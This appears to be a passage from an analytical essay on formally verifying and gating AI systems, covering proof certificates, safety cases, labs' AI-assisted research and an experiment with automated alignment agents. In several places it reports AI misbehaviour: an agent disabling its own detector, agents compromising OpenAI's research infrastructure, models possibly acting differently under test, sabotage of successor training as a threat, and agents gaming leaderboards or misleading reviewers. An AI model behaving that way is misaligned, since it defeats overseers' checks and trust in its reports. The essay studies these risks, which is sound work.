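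The tools are also meant for systems that have no simple backup action like braking. Suppose a neural network balances a power grid. A second network can learn a certificate, a function that assigns a nonnegative number to every state of the grid and at least 1 to any blackout state. If the number never rises on average from one step to the next, the probability of ever reaching a blackout is at most its starting value. A starting value of 0.001 gives a limit of one in 1,000. This limit follows from Ville's inequality, which the betting tests also use.

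Here the proof covers the learned controller itself and gives a probability bound at level 9. Finding a suitable function may take a lot of training, but a small trusted program can check it. The check has to cover every state, so it is limited to the same network sizes as other network verification. The bound also depends on the model of the grid.

The programme runs until the end of 2027, and its results so far are mainly theoretical. For example, Ammann cites an April 2026 paper by Capucci and Myers, two ARIA-funded researchers, on combining certificates for the parts of a system. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists active work on certifying AI agents and on certificates like the one for the power grid, and funding for cybersecurity projects is still open. ARIA is not known to have deployed a frontier AI system behind a gatekeeper. Its move towards software is sensible, because a processor's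 manual is a far better world model of the processor than any existing model of human society.

### What the world model leaves out

Critics doubt that anyone can write an adequate model of the physical or social world. In one of Dalrymple and colleagues' own examples, an AI system would screen orders for synthetic DNA and verify that the risk of harmful use is below a set limit. Its world model would have to connect molecular structures with disease. In 2022, it was a major achievement when researchers at the University of Illinois simulated 20 minutes in the life of a single bacterial cell with an exceptionally small set of genes, whereas a human body has tens of trillions of far more complicated cells.

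A narrower specification avoids most of this difficulty. A synthesiser could refuse any sequence that closely matches an entry on a list of known pathogens. Whether a sequence matches depends only on its letters, so the proof requires no model of disease. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend starting with machines of this kind. But the proof would not cover new pathogens, and the ability to design them is one of the main dangers of more capable AI.

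They also reply that an AI system capable of threatening humanity would have to carry out complicated plans reliably, which would show that accurate world models are possible. This is not very convincing, because a planner has to predict only the events that matter to its plan and can correct mistakes along the way, while a verifier has to cover everything that might happen. The planner's model might also be as unreadable as the rest of its network. A better reply is that every approach to safety makes assumptions about the world, and people can dispute them more easily once someone has written them down.

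Another objection is that a proof holds only for the model. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who warns that a safety proof might become irrelevant the next time physicists revise their theories. Dalrymple and colleagues answer that current theories are extremely accurate under the conditions in which AI systems operate.

Ordinary events that the model omits are a more serious problem. Suppose the model assumes that the car ahead needs 50 metres to stop, but that car hits a stationary lorry and stops within a few metres. A car following 30 metres behind will crash, even though the proof contains no mistake. A more conservative model could allow the car ahead to stop instantly, but the follower would then need a gap of 80 metres. Other drivers would keep changing lanes into that gap, which neither model includes.

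Dalrymple and colleagues also recommend monitoring the system while it runs. If observations contradict the world model, a backup controller takes over and brings the system to a safe state. This works when the contradiction appears early enough. For example, a sensor could detect rain and make the car leave a longer gap. With the lorry, the first contradictory observation comes when the following vehicle no longer has room to stop. For a chatbot that slowly misleads its users, it isn't clear what a monitor should look for.

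Limiting how long a system may run can reduce the number of events the world model has to cover. For example, the system may run for a day and must then pass verification again before it continues. This works better for a power grid, where operators can forecast the next day's demand and weather, than for a system whose mistakes take years to show.

### What the specification leaves out

The car's specification covers only the gap ahead, so it doesn't cover the driver behind, who may crash into the car when it brakes hard. A car that never leaves the garage also meets the specification. Engineers can add rules for these cases because they know roughly what safe driving involves.

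Specifying that a chatbot never gives harmful advice is much harder. Whether advice is harmful depends on countless facts about the person who follows it, and people disagree about what counts as harm. A measurable substitute may work well until a system optimises for it, as with the agent that disabled its own detector for imitated tool calls.

Dalrymple and colleagues suggest specifying the whole system instead of its parts, as Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry recommend, and using conservative rules that forbid some harmless actions along with the harmful ones. AI systems could help by proposing specifications and finding cases where two of them conflict, so that people can choose between them.

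They add that most approaches to AI safety need a formal specification anyway. Statistical tests have less need for one, since they require only people who can recognise a failure, as with the lung scans.

### Proofs have become much cheaper

Until recently, the labour involved was itself a strong argument against these proposals. Recent work in mathematics shows how much this has changed. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes a computer-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups. The original proof took about 100 mathematicians some 15,000 pages. Under the direction of Axiom's staff, dozens of AI agents rewrote it in 24 days as 43.1 million lines of Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check. They found 34 places where the published argument needed more than a minor correction. *The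 Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* (Cureton, Ilin and colleagues) reports that the most serious concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem, which the agents proved by a different route.

In September 2026, Anthropic published a complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which dozens of agents had written in 11 days. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes how 1,000 agents running an early version of that model reproduced the result. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) gives a time of 30 hours. If this was the run with 1,000 agents, it took up to 1,250 agent-days, compared with about 550 for 50 agents over 11 days. The speedup may therefore have come mostly from running more agents in parallel.

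The same methods work on ordinary software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports a project with the company Theorem, in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The libraries already had fuzz tests, which run a program on many varied inputs to try to make it crash. Claude turned 239 of these tests into theorems. Each theorem covers every input under 64 megabytes and rules out crashes, memory errors and failed assertions.

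The project took a few weeks and produced about 180 million lines of proof. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) gives an average of 600,000 lines for a program of 18,000 machine instructions, or about 33 lines per instruction. Human proofs tend to be shorter. Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025) reports that the CompCert compiler's proofs are eight times as long as the compiler. But people don't have to read the machine-written proofs, and Kleppmann's *Prediction* (2025) points out that the proof checker rejects any invalid proof that a language model writes.

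At roughly ten tokens per line, 180 million lines are 1.8 billion tokens, which would cost about $72,000 at Claude Fable 5.2's price of $40 per million tokens, or about $300 per theorem. The full cost would be higher, since agents also read files and discard failed attempts. Even at many times this price, a gate could require a new proof after every change to a program. That was impractical when one new feature in seL4 took a person-year to verify.

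The guarantees apply only to a model of a RISC-V processor running Linux, with a single thread and a fixed amount of memory, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). They don't show that the libraries have no other bugs. Claude also found and fixed previously undetected bugs in the process, hundreds of them by OpenNET's count, which is good evidence that the proofs add something to testing.

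### Where the theorems come from

In all these projects, the statement to prove already existed or was easy to write. Fermat's Last Theorem can be stated in one line, and the theorems about crashes came from the fuzz tests. Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's version of the compression program zlib follows its published standard, which served as the specification. An old version of a program can also serve as the specification. Fonseca's *Full-stack verification is the new trend* describes how an agent from the company Harmonic proved that a faster version of a C library for large-number arithmetic is equivalent to the original. A self-modifying agent could use such proofs whenever it makes its own code faster without changing what the code does.

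Most software has no complete specification. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) deals with bugs that violate a program's implicit rules, much like the swapped fields in one of Philipp's verified programs. Anthropic tried four ways of finding such bugs with language models, and the simplest worked best. A language model can help find missing rules, but it can't show that it has found all of them.

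Researchers are beginning to verify the programs that run neural networks. Fonseca reports that the company SF-Tensor is translating the definition of PTX, a low-level language for Nvidia's graphics processors, into Lean. It wants to prove that the small programs that do a network's arithmetic are correct. Together with work on the software that serves language models, this could eventually show that a computer calculates exactly the outputs that the weights determine, though it would not show that the outputs are good.

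Reducing the compute needed for proof search doesn't remove the main obstacle to proving the weights themselves safe, which is the lack of a definition of, say, a pedestrian. Even with a definition, the claim that a perception network never misses a pedestrian would almost certainly be false, and so unprovable, because every such network makes some mistakes. A true theorem has to list the exceptions or state how often they occur. That frequency depends on which scenes the car meets, and people can only learn that by sampling real traffic. Some true theorems may also have no proof short enough to write down, however good the prover is.

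The theorem therefore needs at least as much protection as the proof checker. Ammann expects trust to concentrate in specifications and assumptions as AI systems produce more proofs, and part of ARIA's programme aims to help people audit them. If the proposer also writes the specification, it can obtain a valid certificate by weakening a requirement, deliberately or not. A gate can prevent this by keeping the old specification in force until people approve a new one. The specification must then be short enough for people to read, which is easy when it only requires a 2-metre gap but may be impossible when it must cover everything people want from a general-purpose assistant.

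## AI systems that help train their successors at the leading laboratories

No laboratory has a specification that covers everything people want from a general-purpose assistant, but the leading laboratories already use such assistants to build the next ones. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* defines recursive self-improvement as an AI system designing and developing its own successor with full autonomy. Anthropic says it has not reached that point. For now, people and AI agents share the work, and a mixture of code review, experiments, evaluations and human judgement determines which changes are accepted.

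### How much of the work AI does

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) reports that its agents can carry out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, agents in the research organisation were doing 3.1 eight-hour days of work for every day of human work. People still set the priorities, judge which results to pursue, and decide whether to deploy a system. More than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention.

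The follow-up, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), estimates that in October agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks without help, up from 23% in March. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models. At Anthropic, AI leads about 26% of research and development work and collaborates on 90%, according to company figures reported in Scribner's *The AI doomsday fear hidden in self-improving AI* (2026).

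METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, had staff at Anthropic for eleven weeks to study how AI affects the company's progress. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on an index of benchmarks have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, so the interval understates the uncertainty. METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of the acceleration.

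Outsiders can't check most of this, because Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence that METR found most informative. The numbers measure the rate of progress, which a laboratory could double with or without a reliable way to reject bad changes.

### What the laboratories check before adopting a change

AI systems now write much of the code that trains and runs new models. Salvaggio (2026) notes in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* that Claude had written 80% of Anthropic's merged code by May. OpenAI says researchers test an idea at scale, look for bugs and unsafe behaviour during training, and then add what works to a core training run. These checks can catch many mistakes, but OpenAI's September report gives no probability that a harmful change gets through them. AI-written proofs could cover some of this code, but no laboratory is known to require them for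 its training code.

Review may also become harder as the amount of code grows. Epoch AI, a research organisation, had language models estimate how long each change to OpenAI's public Codex repository would have taken an engineer without AI. By this measure, contributors produced more than 24 hours' worth of work on 8% of their working days in the second quarter of 2026, up from 2% a year earlier. Epoch AI treats the estimates as an upper limit on the time saved. The estimates do not measure how carefully anyone read the changes.

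Training data are harder to review than code because the effect of an example may not show until the model has trained on it. Developers can check where the data came from and remove obvious problems, but most of the evidence of the data's effects comes from evaluating the trained model.

Graders and tests need particular care. A grader that rewards wrong answers during training trains the model to give them, and if the laboratory also uses that grader to decide whether to accept the model, the same errors may let it pass. OpenAI uses an AI agent to classify whether its agents succeeded at their tasks, and its success rates leave out tasks with uncertain outcomes. OpenAI acknowledges that such measures are hard to validate, and its September report gives no error rate for the classifier. Comparing a random sample of the classifier's verdicts with experts' verdicts would give an estimate of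 that rate, at least for tasks like those in the sample.

The finished weights get the most thorough examination, including capability tests, safety evaluations and sometimes an outside assessment. Developers can run a frozen model as often as their budget allows, so a statistical guarantee is possible here. But the laboratories usually state their overall conclusions about catastrophic risk in words, such as "very low", without an error probability.

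The agents doing the research also need checking, because they can cause harm before any new model exists. In July 2026 OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It shut down the service that ran training environments, restored it with tighter restrictions, and paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. In August it placed further restrictions on its strongest model, Astra, after early evidence of dangerous hacking abilities. The computing power allocated to Astra-class models in the affected work fell by 59.2% in a week, but increases for other models offset about 85% of the drop. Restricting one model can therefore shift research to others, which then need equally good checks.

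### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. It breaks a main claim into smaller claims until each has evidence behind it. A laboratory can then combine proofs, test results and expert judgement, and reviewers can see where the argument depends on an assumption.

Suppose a laboratory claims that a model will almost never sabotage its successor's training without being caught. In 2,995 test runs, the model never attempts sabotage, so its rate of attempts is below 0.1% with 95% confidence. In a separate exercise, a monitor catches 90% of staged attempts. If both figures also hold in real work, undetected sabotage happens in fewer than one run in 10,000.

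The two figures come from tests, and they don't show that the same results would hold in real use. The model might recognise the tests and behave differently, and real attempts might be harder to spot than staged ones. The safety case has to assume that neither problem undermines the figures, and it has to state and defend each assumption as a separate claim. If the case rests on five claims and each has a 5% chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one is wrong could be as high as 25%, however precise the test results are.

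Anthropic's pilot risk report in 2025 argued that the risk of sabotage from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low but not negligible. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) explains that the report also extended this conclusion to future models within a specified scope. This extension resembles a change control plan for medical software, and it is safe only if the scope excludes models for which the argument could fail.

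In February 2026 Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 or a weaker model automating research and development. METR (2026) found the argument inadequate but accepted its conclusion because of other evidence, including its own evaluations. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey with a small sample, coarse questions and a framing that METR criticised, and it had counted one missing answer as a "no". Small samples are a serious limitation because even if all 15 people in a random sample gave the same answer, up to 18% of the staff could still disagree, at 95% confidence. Staff opinions are also only indirect evidence about what a model can do.

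The next dispute was over how much AI had sped up Anthropic's research. The company's public risk report in August said that AI had sped it up, but "not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version gave a central estimate just below 2 and said a higher value was plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but said they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold, which readers of the public version could not have discovered.

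### AI agents that reduced ten measured failures

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) reports the most detailed public test of AI agents improving another model's safety. The test covered ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief), power seeking and compliance with disguised harmful requests, and used a small open model with roughly 2 to 7 billion parameters for each.

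Five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, and wrote a short paper describing it before seeing any results. Another copy of Claude checked the code for banned shortcuts, such as using benchmark data or copying answers from a stronger model. The agent then trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor, and a separate evaluator scored it. The agents could read each other's results and build on them.

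Three to five benchmarks measured each failure. For each benchmark, Chen and colleagues calculated how much of the gap to a perfect score the method had closed:

closed = (new score − original score) / (1 − original score)

A rise from 60% to 80% closes half the gap to 100%. The agents tried to maximise the geometric mean of the share closed on each benchmark. If a method closes 50%, 50% and 2% of the gap on three benchmarks, the ordinary mean is 34% but the geometric mean is 17%. A method scores zero if its result on even one benchmark doesn't improve, so agents can't succeed by fitting one test and ignoring the rest.

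Chen and colleagues kept a further benchmark for each failure hidden from the agents. For all ten failures, the method that scored highest on the visible benchmarks also beat the untrained model on the hidden one. They then used the hidden benchmark to choose among the leading methods, so its scores for the chosen methods were no longer unbiased. To get an unbiased score, they used Petri, an automated tool that puts a model through simulated conversations designed to bring out bad behaviour. The chosen methods did better than the original models for almost every failure and conversation length. The improvements also carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger.

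Twenty-eight safety researchers contributed 30 ideas covering seven of the failures. The best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favored the agents, because the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' best score was the highest of about 150 attempts. If 150 methods were equally good and their measured scores varied by chance with a standard deviation of 2 points, the highest score would typically be about 5 points too high. More informatively, agents that started from a human idea did no better than agents that chose their own direction.

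### What the experiment can support

The clearest statistical result comes from the hidden benchmarks, where the agents' methods succeeded ten times out of ten. If the methods were equally likely to help or hurt on an unseen benchmark, the chance of this would be 1 in 1,024. If the ten failures were a random sample, the result would show with 95% confidence that the procedure works for at least 74% of similar failures. But Chen and colleagues chose widely studied failures with good benchmarks, so the figure doesn't apply to failures that nobody has learned to measure.

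This claim is about the search procedure, but a gate is a decision about a particular model. The benchmarks are evidence of that model's average scores on questions of the same kind, but they don't show that bad behaviour has become rare. In two comparisons on sycophancy, the complete system closed only 23.3% and 29.4% of the gap.

The check for lost capabilities can easily miss a real loss. It rejects a method only if the trained model's 95% confidence interval on a benchmark of knowledge, mathematics or instruction-following lies entirely below the original model's. Suppose such a benchmark has 500 questions and the original model gets 70% right. Each interval extends about 4 points either way, so the measured score must fall by about 8 points before the check rejects the method. A method that lowers true accuracy by 4 points would pass more than 90% of the time. The non-inferiority tests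 for medical software require evidence that the candidate is not unacceptably worse, whereas this check passes a method unless there is strong evidence of harm.

Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In 26 cases, an agent submitted the same method again, hoping for a luckier score. One of these reruns reached the top three on its leaderboard. An error budget would discourage this because every submission would use up part of the budget. In other cases, agents copied a benchmark's format or tried to mislead the reviewer, and none of those attempts reached the top three. Since a language model did the monitoring, the true rate of cheating may be higher.

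In a smaller experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had not yet received most of its safety training. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the best result, which used only about 2,400 training examples, scored 65% on a Petri audit of all ten failures, compared with 72% for the released model. This experiment is much closer to the situation at a laboratory, but its statistical evidence is weaker because Sonnet 5 was trying to raise the Petri score itself, so Petri could no longer serve as an independent test.

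The method also depends on quick feedback. On one processor, 150 training runs of 30 minutes each take 75 hours. If a failure appears only after an agent has worked for three days, testing 150 methods once each takes 450 days of running time. Chen and colleagues therefore expect that safety may improve more slowly than capabilities, for which feedback is easier to get.

### Choosing safety research without a score

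Somebody also has to decide which failures to study and whether a proposed test measures the right thing. In *TASTE* (2026), Baig, Joren and Benton asked whether AI models can judge proposals for safety research. *IdeaTaste* (2026) tested the related skill of writing good proposals. It compared more than 90,000 proposals by six models, across four research areas, with papers that researchers published in 2026. The models often picked the same tasks and methods as the researchers but rarely arrived at the same concrete approaches. In a blind review, experts rated the AI proposals closest to the human papers on presentation and furthest behind on chance of success. This is a problem for a gate that relies on people reading proposals, because a weak idea may look convincing.

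*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) considers a series of AI agents, each of which helps people make the next one safe. It describes how this could go wrong even if no AI system is trying to sabotage the research. At some step, the research and the safety assessment based on it could look compelling but contain a serious mistake that neither people nor agents notice. The laboratory would then be confident in an unsafe model. More test runs would not help if the mistake were in the choice of test.

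The experiment by Chen and colleagues avoids this problem because people fixed the benchmarks in advance. Its success is therefore compatible with the weak proposals in *IdeaTaste*. AI agents are already good at finding ways to raise a given safety score, but there is little evidence that they can be trusted to choose the score.

### What to require before people review less

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for progress that AI has dramatically accelerated. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), Anthropic meets the threshold when it observes or expects overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and the increase plausibly comes from AI automating that research. Cotra, who works at METR, thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. Anthropic said more cautiously in a securities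 filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

A threshold like this needs a rule for handling uncertainty. METR's interval for the rate of progress on benchmarks runs from 1.5 to 2.8. The company has crossed the threshold if a factor of 2 only has to be plausible, but not if the whole interval must lie above 2. The first rule makes more sense for a warning, because acting late is probably worse than an unnecessary review. Crossing the threshold shows only that more scrutiny is needed, not what evidence would be enough to continue.

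OpenAI's September report sets no numerical limit of this kind. It says the company doesn't yet know how to reach full recursive self-improvement safely and will slow down or stop if it can't provide adequate safeguards. OpenAI also wants the law to require companies to track their progress publicly. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has gone further and called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules, according to *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026).

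Other proposals try to separate ordinary assistance from riskier arrangements. Jackson, in *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, written for the Institute for Security and Technology, a US nonprofit, asks how to tell routine AI development from true recursive self-improvement and which configurations call for stronger safeguards. An article on the Chinese site Huxiu suggests five levels:

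| Level | What the AI system does | Proposed requirement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary research assistance | No extra restrictions |
| 2 | Optimises automatically towards a fixed goal | Isolation and stored logs |
| 3 | Proposes hypotheses and changes the system's structure | Limited resources and permissions, outside tests |
| 4 | Carries out most of the research | Special licence and continuous audits |
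| 5 | Full recursive self-improvement | No unsupervised development; top-level security and joint international evaluation for every experiment |

The agents in Chen and colleagues' experiment would probably be at level 3, since they invent their own training methods. The proposal would also stop one system from controlling every step of the loop and require people to approve all major changes before deployment. These rules protect the approval process from the system proposing changes, but the proposal's outside tests would still need a stated population and error rate to give a statistical guarantee.

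Conitzer (2026) argues in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* that people don't have clear frameworks for thinking about the likely outcomes of recursive self-improvement. He also analyses the decision to start it as a game between two parties. In a simple game of this kind, two laboratories each get 100 if both wait. If only one starts, it gets 110 and the other gets 40, and if both start, each gets 75. But if at least one starts, there is a probability p of a catastrophe that leaves both with nothing.

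If the rival starts, starting is always better than waiting, because 75 is more than 40 and the laboratory faces the risk either way. If the rival waits, starting is better only when 110 × (1 − p) is more than 100, that is, when p is below about 9%. If p is 20%, both laboratories will wait as long as each trusts the other to do so. If p is 5%, both will start and expect about 71 each, although both would do better if both waited. A safety case that mistakenly puts the risk at 5% when it is 20% could therefore set off a race that neither laboratory would otherwise have chosen.

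Some people want limits now. Speaking for the Future of Life Institute in *We must pressure AI companies*, Brakel (2026) repeats a call by the UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, for companies to limit recursive self-improvement until research has made it safe, and also wants independent, binding oversight. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano has called for a pause until alignment and security are in much better shape. The case for such limits doesn't depend on a precise estimate of the risk, which is an advantage while nobody has one. But a pause eventually needs a standard of evidence for ending it.

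Salvaggio doubts that the loop will work as its supporters expect. Current training works best on tasks with answers a computer can check, and he argues that progress on these doesn't imply progress on everything else a system would need to improve itself. He cites a study in which AI agents worked on research questions from unpublished papers and the human researchers graded the results. The agents handled the engineering but did badly at choosing hypotheses, using feedback and abandoning failed approaches. Scribner describes critics who likewise see mostly coding being automated.

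These doubts are a good reason to distrust forecasts of an imminent explosion in capabilities, but a gate is still needed. Sonnet 5 changed the weights of a more capable model, and for that it needed only a score to raise and permission to keep trying, not good research taste.
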